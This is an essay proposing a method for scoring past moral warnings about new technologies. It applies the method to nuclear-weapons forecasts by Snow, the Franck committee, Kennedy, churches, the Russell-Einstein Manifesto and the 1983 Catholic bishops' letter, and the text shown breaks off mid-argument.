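# How accurate were moral warnings about new technologies? Nuclear weapons, IVF, genetic engineering, the internet and social media

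## What a moral warning is and how to score one

A moral warning is a public statement by an institution or a recognised thinker, made before anyone knows the outcome, that a technology will do harm or wrong. Such warnings are old, but they multiplied after 1945, when the atomic bomb gave physicists, clergy and philosophers a common subject. In vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body), genetic engineering, the internet and social media each prompted many warnings too.

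Religious bodies issue moral warnings, as the Vatican did when it condemned IVF in 1987. Scientific academies do too. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to put off certain experiments with spliced genes. Governments appoint commissions, such as the one chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report shaped British law on human embryos. Well-known individuals also issue warnings. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that the world was drifting toward "unparalleled catastrophe". Mueller (2018) quotes this remark in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* in order to reject it.

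Moral warnings are hard to mark right or wrong because most of them mix a forecast with a moral judgement. For example, a critic might say, "IVF offends human dignity and will damage the children." Doctors can check the second claim but not the first. Many warnings also predict harm only if governments fail to act, which makes them hard to score when governments do half of what the critic asked. The most difficult warnings to score are those that people heed, because preventing the harm makes the forecast look wrong.

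A moral warning can be scored claim by claim. A claim is one checkable statement within the warning. Before looking at what happened, the scorer writes down the claim's condition, deadline and stated cause. Einstein's remark has a cause (old habits of thought in a world with new weapons) but no deadline, so years without a catastrophe can't refute it.

Writing these things down early guards against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups of readers different endings, then asked how likely each ending had looked from the account alone. People who had heard an ending rated it more likely than people who had heard none. The same bias makes a vague warning seem prophetic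 after a disaster and a sensible one seem foolish after a quiet decade.

It also affects which warnings people remember, so the selection must follow a rule. A warning counts if it was prominent, came before the outcome, concerned one of the five technologies, and contained at least one checkable claim. Prominent means that an institution or a recognised thinker put it where politicians and the press would see it. This condition matters most, because somebody has predicted almost everything, and a scorer who could search every pamphlet would find someone who predicted each disaster.

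### Six verdicts

Suppose an engineer warns that a new dam will burst in an earthquake within twenty years unless the owners reinforce it. Each claim in such a warning gets one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm came, roughly through the cause the warning named | The owners do nothing, and an earthquake breaks the dam in year twelve |
| Right for the wrong reasons | The harm came through a cause the warning did not name | The dam bursts in year twelve because the concrete was bad |
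| False alarm | The condition was met, enough time passed, and the harm did not come | The owners do nothing, and the dam stands after twenty years |
| Averted | The harm did not come because people acted, and separate evidence shows the danger was real | The owners reinforce the dam, and an unreinforced twin in the next valley bursts |
| Open | Too little time has passed, or the evidence is disputed | It is year five |
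| Value claim | A judgement that something is wrong in itself, which no outcome can confirm or refute | "Nobody has the right to drown that valley" |

Separating a correct forecast from one that came true for a different reason matters because people act on the reason given. Owners who trusted the engineer would have braced the dam against earthquakes and still lost it to bad concrete.

"Averted" is the verdict most open to abuse, since anyone whose forecast failed can say that people listened. It therefore needs evidence from outside the warning. One source is cases where the precaution lapsed or never applied. Measles returns where vaccination rates fall, which is good evidence that vaccination suppresses it elsewhere. If a harm doesn't occur even where nobody took the precaution, the alarm was probably false. The other source is direct experiments on the hazard, such as those biologists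 ran on mice with gene-spliced bacteria in the years after the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of such work.

Where neither kind of evidence exists, the claim stays open. This is hard on people whose warnings others acted on, but it also protects them from critics, because calling a warning a false alarm requires evidence too. A 2013 European Environment Agency report reviewed 88 supposed false alarms and accepted four as genuine.

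### Two shares that can point in opposite directions

The tally needs to include missed harms as well as warnings. A missed harm is a serious harm that no prominent warning covered in advance.

| | Harm came | Harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned** | Borne out (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| **Not warned** | Missed harm (*c*) | Nothing feared, nothing happened (*d*) |

The share of warnings that came true is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the share of harms that someone warned of is *a* / (*a* + *c*). Neither share requires *d*, which nobody can fill in because nobody keeps a list of harms that nobody feared and that never happened.

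The two can differ enormously. Imagine a period in which twenty serious harms came, and two critics who lived through it.

| | Warnings | Borne out | False alarms | Missed harms | Share of warnings borne out | Share of harms warned of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing critic | 5 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Tireless critic | 90 | 18 | 72 | 2 | 20% | 90% |

The critic who warns rarely is nearly always right but would have left the public unprepared for sixteen of twenty harms, while the critic who warns often is usually wrong but misses almost none. Which critic is more useful depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm. If a false alarm wastes a committee's afternoon and a missed harm kills people, the critic who warns often is more useful.

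The share of warnings of one kind that were borne out, such as warnings by academies about laboratory hazards, is a base rate, a starting estimate for the next warning of that kind. Scorers leave open claims and value claims out of the calculation. The result also depends on how they count claims that were right for the wrong reasons and claims about harms that were averted. Suppose six claims were borne out, two were right for the wrong reasons, four were false alarms and two were about averted harms. A strict count leaves out the averted pair and gives no credit for being right for the wrong reasons, so the rate is six out of twelve, or 50%. A generous count credits both groups, so the rate is ten out of fourteen, or 71%. Scorers should report both figures.

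### A worked example: C. P. Snow's "certainty" of 1960

In December 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, presented the American Association for the Advancement of Science with a choice in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. The nuclear powers could accept a restriction of their armaments, beginning "just as a token" with an agreement to stop nuclear tests. Without a test agreement, he said, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would accelerate and other countries would join in. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would be going off within ten at most. He admitted that an agreement carried risks, but said the alternative was "not a risk but a certainty".

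Snow argued that physicists knew from their own work that plutonium is relatively easy to make, and that a dozen or more states could arm themselves in perhaps six years. If enough states make enough bombs, he reasoned, the odds are that some will explode through accident, folly or madness. The cause of the danger, on his account, was the number of weapons and the number of governments holding them. Snow added that scientists have a moral duty to say what they know, however unpopular it makes them at home. That is a value claim, so the events of the 1960s can't show whether it was right.

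His deadlines fell at the end of 1966 and the end of 1970. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates China's first test to 16 October 1964, before the first of these deadlines. By 1966 China had about 20 warheads, according to estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reposted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

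The prediction about "several other states" was less accurate. France went from no warheads in 1960 to 36 by 1966, but it had exploded its first device ten months before the address, so predicting this took little foresight. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb; Axios' *How the world's nuclear stockpiles have shifted since Hiroshima* (2020) gives 1966 or 1967 as the likely date, which is right on the deadline. The next newcomer, India, first tested in 1974, so at most two states besides China fit the prediction. Counting Britain would make three, but it already had about 30 warheads when Snow spoke.

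The arms race continued. The CNDP table lists 22,069 warheads worldwide in 1960 and 38,696 in 1970, and the Soviet stock grew sevenfold over the decade. Whether the race accelerated depends on the measure. Annual growth in the world total fell from about 5,500 warheads in 1960 to about 1,000 in 1966, which suggests the race was slowing, but the Soviet Union was adding slightly more warheads each year at the end of the decade than at the start.

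No bomb went off in the sense he meant. No government used one in war. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents involving American weapons, and although conventional explosives blew up in some of them, none caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Nobody has published an equally full account for the other nuclear powers, but no accidental nuclear explosion of one of their weapons has come to light.

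On its face, then, the last and gravest forecast failed. Mueller lists the "certainty" among the disasters that never happened, but leaves out its condition. That condition matters because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did sign an agreement on tests in August 1963.

The 1963 test ban treaty only partly matched the agreement Snow had asked for. When he spoke, the three powers were in the middle of a pause in testing that lasted nearly three years without a treaty. Talks on a permanent ban broke down after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and the pause ended in 1961. The treaty, reproduced in the US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive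 debris crossed the testing country's border, and its preamble left an end to all testing for later negotiation. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. For the superpowers, underground testing became routine, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The testing tally has 468 explosions from 1964 to 1970, about 67 a year, more than in any single year before 1958.

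On a strict reading, the condition was therefore met, because testing did not stop and the restriction of armaments that a test ban was supposed to begin did not follow. The bombs did not go off within ten years, so the warning was a false alarm. On a loose reading, "no agreement on tests" stopped being true in August 1963, so the forecast for a world without an agreement could not be checked.

A defender of Snow might go further and call the harm averted, but that verdict depends on whether the treaty removed the danger. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the view that the treaty slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive, but did little about the superpowers' arms race. This gives some support for "averted" on the number of nuclear states, though it is one historian's judgement, and the State Department thought the treaty had little practical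 effect on weapons development. The case that the treaty averted detonations is poor, because nothing in it made a stored bomb safer and the world's stock grew by three quarters in the decade. France and China never joined the treaty and had no known accidental explosions, but with about 110 warheads between them in 1970 they are a small sample.

The accident record is the closest thing to an experiment on the hazard itself. Bombs were lost, burned or dropped at Goldsboro in 1961, Palomares in 1966 and Thule in 1968, all within the ten years. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are only partly reassuring. If the accidents had all been alike, which they were not, the record would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a chance of nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident. A 5% chance would easily fit the record.

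The loose reading also creates a problem for him. If the 1963 treaty was the agreement he wanted, then China got its bomb fourteen months after it, so the lack of an agreement cannot be the reason.

| Claim | If the 1963 treaty was not the agreement he meant | If it was |
|---|---|---|
| The arms race continues and accelerates | Continuing: borne out. Accelerating: false alarm on the world total | Continuing: right for the wrong reasons. Accelerating: open |
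| China has bombs by the end of 1966 | Borne out | Right for the wrong reasons |
| So do several other states | False alarm, narrowly | Open |
| Some bombs go off by the end of 1970 | False alarm | Open |
| Scientists have a duty to speak | Value claim | Value claim |

The strict reading is better, because Snow himself called a test agreement a token, the start of a restriction on armaments. The world got a partial test agreement and no such restriction.

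A warning that a disaster is certain can be a false alarm even if the danger is real. Suppose "certainty" means a 99% chance of an explosion within ten years, with the same risk *p* every year. Then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.99, and *p* is about 37% a year. A decade without an explosion is very strong evidence against a risk of that size, but only weak evidence against a risk of 5% a year, which would leave a 60% chance of such a decade. Rendall, in a 2022 paper, makes the statistical argument without a deadline, claiming that deterrence cannot last for ever and so nuclear war is inevitable in the long run. A nuclear war could bear that claim out, but because it has no date, no number of years without a war could make it a false alarm.

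## Nuclear weapons: warnings of an arms race and of spread to many states

Fifteen years before Snow's address, some of the scientists building the atomic bomb forecast the arms race he described. On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven of them at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago finished a secret paper for the War Department, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and to show it first to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. James Franck, who chaired the group, was a Nobel laureate in physics who had left Germany after the Nazis took power.

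Most of their forecasts depended on governments failing to agree on effective international control of the bomb. Governments did fail, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. The paper became a public warning only in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) lists what army censors changed. The printed version lacked a closing sentence about dispersing cities but kept the main forecasts, whose outcomes were still unknown.

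### The secret and the race

Franck and his colleagues thought it foolish to expect secrecy to protect the United States for more than a few years. Physicists abroad already knew the basic facts, and Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps even if Washington kept them secret. The United States also could not corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very unlikely to have none. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima.

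The committee expected rivals to work out the bomb for themselves, but Soviet agents passed on the design of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and run a reactor. Even if espionage saved its physicists two or three years, the secret would have lasted only six or seven years without it, so the forecast still counts as correct.

The committee also wrote that a race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. This forecast was right too. Soviet physicists had run a small bomb project since 1943, but Stalin decided to push for a weapon in 1945, according to the CIA historian Steury (2005) in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The committee urged caution because it thought bombing Japan without warning would wreck the chance of an agreement. We can't tell whether it was right about that, because nobody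 tried demonstrating the bomb on a barren island instead.

The committee guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight or ten to draw even. The first estimate was almost exact, and the second was right for weapon design but not for the number of weapons. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American one (Wilson Center, *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*), and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Its stock of weapons remained far smaller than the American one. Yusuf (2009) reports in *Predicting Proliferation*, a survey of nuclear forecasts for the Brookings Institution, that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in 1961. In 1969, American analysts were still describing parity as something Moscow would seek.

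The scientists underestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would become more powerful. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years. The first test, in New Mexico, reached about that yield five weeks later, and by 1955 the United States had tested weapons several hundred times as strong.

### Why the scientists beat the intelligence analysts

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was responsible for predicting when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb, had more information than the Chicago committee, but its prediction was less accurate.

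| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| June 1945 (Franck committee) | Three or four years after the first demonstration, so 1948 or 1949 |
| October 1946 (CIA) | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 (CIA) | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 (CIA) | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 (CIA) | The same, five days before the test |

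In September 1949, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test, the office again estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953, according to Burr in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Its analysts had so little contact with scientific intelligence that they were still using the old date.

The analysts were also nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had worked for the bomb project's own intelligence section, so expertise doesn't explain the gap. According to Steury, they erred mainly because they misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts trusted these over newer evidence.

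The best of that evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. In January 1947 a source there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw that their estimate of Soviet ore was too low to support a programme of this size, but they kept the estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly. The Soviet Union had been mining usable uranium deposits in the Urals since 1946 at the latest. British intelligence also relied on the supposed ore shortage and forecast a bomb by January 1951.

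The Chicago committee didn't know about Bitterfeld. Its members reasoned only that it was unsafe to bet that so large a country had no uranium. This was one successful warning, but outside experts later predicted the spread of the bomb less accurately than the agencies did.

### First strikes and scattered cities

Franck and his colleagues were less accurate about how a nuclear-armed rival would behave. They rejected the idea that fear of retaliation would keep the peace, arguing that a rival afraid of being outnumbered might find the temptation to strike first overwhelming. In their view, one surprise attack could cripple American industry, and the survivors would struggle to retaliate because aircraft would have to carry the bombs across the world.

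The Soviet Union was outnumbered from 1949 until at least the late 1960s, and it never struck. The committee had pictured a few bombs and slow delivery. Both sides went on to build missiles in numbers that made retaliation very hard to prevent. By American calculations of 1964, Yusuf reports, an attacker would need to hit between 300 and 575 separate points to destroy the Soviet missile force of mid-1970. A defender of the committee could say that the temptation existed and Soviet leaders resisted it. Perhaps, but nobody can check a forecast of temptation alone, and the checkable part, the sudden blow, didn't come. (How near the two sides came to war by accident is a separate matter.)

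The committee also wrote that the only apparent protection against nuclear attack was to scatter industry and people until no 500 square miles of the country were worth attacking. It put the area of the United States at six million square miles, which is far too large, but the argument would still work with half that. No American government attempted dispersal on this scale, and no attack came, so dispersal was not the only protection. The committee had limited its claim to a period when bombs were scarce, which was over by 1960. After the first decade, dispersal would not have given much protection.

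### Forecasts of spread

The Chicago scientists expected other countries to build the bomb but did not guess how many. Many people estimated the number from the 1950s on. Yusuf collected their forecasts from declassified American documents and from English-language books and articles, so Soviet and Chinese forecasts are missing. For the years after the Cold War he relied mainly on outside experts, because most of the secret estimates have not been declassified.

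He found that forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread to far more countries, and sooner, than they did, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, listed twelve countries that could each make a few plutonium bombs within five years. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton projected as many as 32 nuclear states by 1995. The agencies were more careful at first, but after China's test in 1964 they became as pessimistic as everyone else. In 1975, a year after India's first test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, built one.

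Yusuf's explanation is that most forecasters counted the countries able to build a bomb without asking which ones wanted to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build a bomb once it was physically able to. By one estimate from the time, Canada had been able to build one since 1957 but had not done so.

This explanation can be checked against a February 1963 memorandum in which Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade. He also graded how much various governments wanted it. Only two of the eight had it by 1973, China with the highest grade and Israel with the next highest. India and South Africa followed later. The five countries with "low" or "unclear" motives produced no bomb within the decade. The grades were a much better guide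 to the spread of the bomb than the count of eight.

Every country that built the bomb had appeared on at least one forecaster's list, though often with the wrong date. But the forecasters also raised many false alarms. Yusuf estimates that if all the countries considered most likely to build the bomb had done so, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

A month later, Kennedy (1963) took the matter to the public in *The President's News Conference*, where he left out the grades and raised the prospect of 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, quoted him as saying there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful", meaning in the test ban talks. Later accounts tend to drop this condition. Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, drops it and also changes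 his upper figure from 25 nuclear states to 25 new ones.

There were four nuclear powers when he spoke, six by 1970, and seven by 1975, counting India, whose government called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states, with a total of about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

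### Did treaties and guarantees keep the number down?

Defenders of the forecasts reply that the number stayed low because governments acted on them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without the bomb promise not to acquire it in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. The treaty had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 now. According to Squassoni, most observers give the treaty the main credit for the low number. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World*, also credit American promises to defend allies, and sanctions on governments caught trying to build a bomb.

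One way to test whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons is to look at countries it did not cover. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and all three have the bomb. South Africa built its bombs before it joined, and North Korea tested one only after announcing its withdrawal. This pattern is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks, because a government set on a bomb has every reason to stay out. Argentina and Brazil, often suspected of seeking the bomb in the 1970s, stayed out until the 1990s and never built one. Iraq joined and ran a secret programme anyway.

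The dates also weaken the case. Kennedy's forecast for 1970 had failed by the time the treaty took effect. American intelligence had dropped Sweden, West Germany and every other industrial country from its leading suspects by 1966, two years before the treaty opened for signature. NATO had existed since 1949, so a forecaster in 1963 should already have allowed for its guarantees.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, goes further and argues that most states never wanted the bomb. Britain and France built theirs despite an American security guarantee. Egypt gave up its programme in the early 1970s with no firm guarantee from anyone, after losing a war to Israel and while Israel's programme was becoming better known. By his count, at most 39 states have ever engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a bomb. Ten succeeded and 28 gave up.

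Those numbers also support the view that the spread was averted. A treaty or an ally could have swayed the 28 countries that wanted a bomb and dropped the idea, and that is more countries than Kennedy feared would get one. Outside pressure clearly worked in a few cases. Brewer and colleagues describe how the United States would threaten to reduce its protection of an ally considering the bomb, or offer to strengthen it. It pressed South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan into the 1980s, and both stopped. These look like averted harms, but two countries are far fewer than the eight or more by which Kennedy's forecast for 1975 exceeded the actual number. It therefore remains uncertain whether that forecast was a false alarm, though the evidence leans that way.

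The next decade may provide a better test, because the precautions are weakening. Brewer and colleagues warned in 2020 that allies were losing trust in American protection, and SIPRI now describes nuclear arms control as breaking down. If several allies build bombs after losing trust in the guarantee, the case that guarantees had restrained them will be much stronger. No ally has done so yet. In 2009 Yusuf, who had seen how earlier forecasts failed, predicted that the nuclear world of 2020 could look much like the one he knew, and the number of nuclear states was the same in both years.

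| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Franck committee, 1945** | |
| Secrecy will fail within a few years | Borne out |
| Without international control, a race will start at once | Borne out |
| Bombing Japan without warning may ruin the chance of an agreement | Open |
| Others will overcome the American lead in three or four years | Borne out |
| They will draw even in eight or ten | Borne out on design, false alarm on numbers |
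| An outnumbered rival may strike first | False alarm |
| Only dispersal can protect the country | False alarm |
| **Kennedy, 1963** | |
| Ten nuclear powers by 1970 | False alarm |
| Fifteen or twenty by 1975 | Open, leaning toward false alarm |

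## Nuclear weapons: warnings of nuclear war

Churches and scientists also warned about what nuclear-armed governments would do with their weapons. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, but this does not show that every forecast of nuclear war was wrong. Many were conditional, and some predicted only the effects of a war, so the absence of one does not test them.

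### The American churches and the example of Hiroshima

On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Samuel McCrea Cavert wired President Truman that using the bomb set an extremely dangerous precedent. Cavert was general secretary of the Federal Council of Churches, which spoke for most of the large American Protestant denominations. Truman answered that when dealing with a beast "you have to treat him as a beast". The history site WW2DB reprints the exchange as *Messages between Cavert and Truman*.

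Bishop G. Bromley Oxnam and the lawyer John Foster Dulles, also speaking for the council, warned in a statement quoted in Time's *Doubts & Fears* that if a professedly Christian nation felt morally free to use atomic energy in this way, people elsewhere would accept that verdict. This, they said, would set the stage for the "sudden and final destruction of mankind".

According to the warning, other countries would follow the American example and use the bomb. None has, and nuclear powers have accepted stalemate or defeat in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan without using it. That part of the warning was a false alarm. Other countries did follow the American example of threatening to use the bomb, which Dulles helped to set as secretary of state in 1954, when he announced that the United States would answer aggression with "massive retaliation".

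The Federal Council of Churches' main statement was *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith* (1946), written by a commission of theologians. It called the surprise bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible" and suggested that American Christians make a gesture of repentance (Niebuhr, *Editorial Note*, 1946). These are value claims. A later commission told the council that retaliation could be justified if an enemy used atomic weapons first, according to Time's *How About the Bomb*. The two positions are compatible, but the churches had moved from urging repentance for the bombings to setting conditions for using atomic weapons.

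### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

By 1955 both superpowers were building hydrogen bombs. On 9 July the philosopher Bertrand Russell published an appeal signed by ten scientists, including Einstein, who signed it in the last days of his life. Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of the appeal, reproduces it as *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955).

The signatories were more careful than Snow, who called a nuclear detonation a "certainty" five years later. They wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race, and that no expert would call the worst results certain. They wrote that radioactive dust would be the cause, killing a minority suddenly and the majority slowly.

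No such war has happened, so the forecast is untested, but the scientific case for it has weakened. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences studied the long-term worldwide effects of a war with 10,000 megatons of explosions and concluded that the human species would survive. If a nuclear war did end humanity, the manifesto would be right about the outcome but probably wrong that fallout would be the main cause.

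The Russell-Einstein Manifesto stated that governments would certainly use nuclear weapons in any future world war. It argued that peacetime promises would not hold, because a side that built hydrogen bombs would beat a side that did not. No third world war has tested this, and the nearest precedent is mixed. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas and did not use them on each other's troops, but Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation can restrain governments even in a total war, though neither Germany nor Britain thought gas would decide the outcome.

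The signatories also told the public that it must either renounce war or put an end to the human race. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* takes this to rule out any less catastrophic alternative. Governments have done neither for 71 years. Some nuclear states have even fought each other and stopped, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026). The forecast has no deadline, so it could still come true, but the choice has been much less urgent than the signatories suggested.

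### The bishops' letter of 1983

On 3 May 1983, at a time of high tension between Washington and Moscow, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States approved *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a long letter on nuclear weapons. Only nine bishops voted against it, according to Pattison (2022), in *'The Challenge of Peace' 40 years later*. The letter states that its statements of moral principle carry more authority than its judgements about policy and fact. This distinction makes its accuracy easier to assess than that of most moral warnings.

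Their central forecast was that a limited nuclear war would probably not stay limited, because commanders under fire would lose strict control, the number of weapons used would rise quickly, and the targets would spread beyond the military. They also asked whether leaders with fragmentary information and little time could make the precise decisions a limited war would require, and whether anyone could rule out computer errors. They admitted the debate was "inconclusive" and put the burden of proof on those who thought a nuclear war could be limited.

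Some Christian thinkers had taken the other side. The Jesuit John Courtney Murray wrote in 1960 that governments had to make limited nuclear war possible because it might be necessary, and that calling this impossible was a kind of determinism. The Methodist Paul Ramsey proposed in 1963 doing this by striking only military targets and keeping such strikes as distinct as possible from attacks on cities.

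Nobody has fought a limited nuclear war, so war games are the closest evidence. In June 1983, weeks after the bishops' vote, the Pentagon ran a game called Proud Prophet, with the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff taking part. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, limited strikes in the game led to a full exchange that killed half a billion people. This supports the bishops only weakly, because the result of one game depends on its rules and players, and these players had no fear of dying.

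The bishops made other forecasts more tentatively. They warned that weapons aimed at the other side's missiles could make war more likely, because a government that feared losing its missiles might fire them early. They also warned that nuclear weapons "might be used if we do not reverse our direction". They gave no dates for these forecasts.

The bishops condemned any attack on cities, even in retaliation, and any intention to kill the innocent as part of deterrence. These are pure value claims. The bishops also condemned starting a nuclear war on any scale, partly because they expected it to escalate. Proof that a small nuclear strike would stay small would refute that part of their argument, but it would not affect the ban on killing civilians.

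The US Catholic bishops did not condemn nuclear deterrence but gave it a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" as a step toward disarmament. Pope Francis later moved the Church away from even this conditional acceptance, according to Pattison, though no event had proved the earlier position wrong.

### Was the letter a failed prophecy?

In 1990, after the communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen, the conservative Catholic monthly Crisis Magazine ran an article entitled "Failed Prophecies". Its author wanted the bishops' letter "recast or cast aside", arguing that the Soviet threat had receded while the nuclear deterrent was still in place. Western governments had modernised their weapons, refused a nuclear freeze and put new missiles in Europe, and the author argued that the cost of keeping up had persuaded Soviet leaders to change course. In the author's view, none of this would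 have happened if the bishops had designed Western policy.

The author preferred *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, a rival document that the Catholic writer Michael Novak published in March 1983. Novak suggested that Soviet leaders might change course if they saw that the United States would maintain deterrence through new inventions. They did change course, which gives him a good claim to foresight, but historians still disagree about how much of the change came from American pressure and how much from Mikhail Gorbachev's own ideas and the failing Soviet economy.

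The article criticizes the bishops' advice more effectively than their forecasts. They had not predicted a war by 1990 or said that the Soviet Union would last, and the article identifies no dated prediction that failed. The bishops did call the arms race a folly that failed to provide the security it promised, and the peaceful end of the Cold War counts against that, but it does not show that the arms race was safe.

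Defenders also point to the arms cuts that followed. The bishops had asked for deep cuts in both superpowers' arsenals. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and the number of warheads worldwide has since fallen from more than 60,000 to about 12,000. Gerard Powers, a peace scholar at the University of Notre Dame whom Pattison interviewed, notes that people had dismissed disarmament as utopian in 1983. But the cuts don't prove that the bishops' warning averted a war, because nobody has shown that a war would have come without the cuts. The 1987 treaty also fits the critics' account, since the new American missiles in Europe gave the United States something to trade.

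The strongest reply is that the danger was real, as several near misses show. The best-known are these:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov helped to calm him.
- In November 1979, a training tape made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack.
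- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false attack.
- On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and he was right.
- In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert.

The last two incidents came within about six months of the letter, and computer error was one of the causes the bishops had named. How close each came to war is less clear. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and the historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer was a real attack.

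In each of the five near misses, someone or something prevented war. But five incidents are weak evidence that the risk was low. By the same test used for the 32 American weapons accidents, they rule out only a chance of war above about 45% per incident.

### The Doomsday Clock

The most famous continuing warning is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first printed it in 1947 with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that position because it "suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. A board of experts now sets the time each year.

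The Doomsday Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin's board moved it to 85 seconds, the closest ever. The board cited the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan, attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, China's growing arsenal and the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The Bulletin's website still showed 85 seconds in November, and Talker News expects the next announcement in January 2027 (*Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?*, 2026).

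The Clock's setting can't support comparisons of risk between periods, such as the former Canadian politician Charlie Angus's claim in *85 Seconds to Disaster* (2026) that the world is closer to catastrophe than at any time in the Cold War. The hands stayed at seven minutes throughout the missile crisis, and their next move, in 1963, was backward. The board also now counts climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence, so the 85-second setting doesn't reflect the risk of nuclear war alone. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* describes the Clock as a way for concerned scientists to remind the public of danger. Such a reminder may be useful, but it can't be scored for accuracy because it gives no probability or deadline.

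### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The ten-year calculation used to test Snow's "certainty" also works for 81 years. If the yearly chance that a government uses a nuclear weapon in war is always *p*, the chance of 81 years in a row without such use is (1 − *p*)^81.

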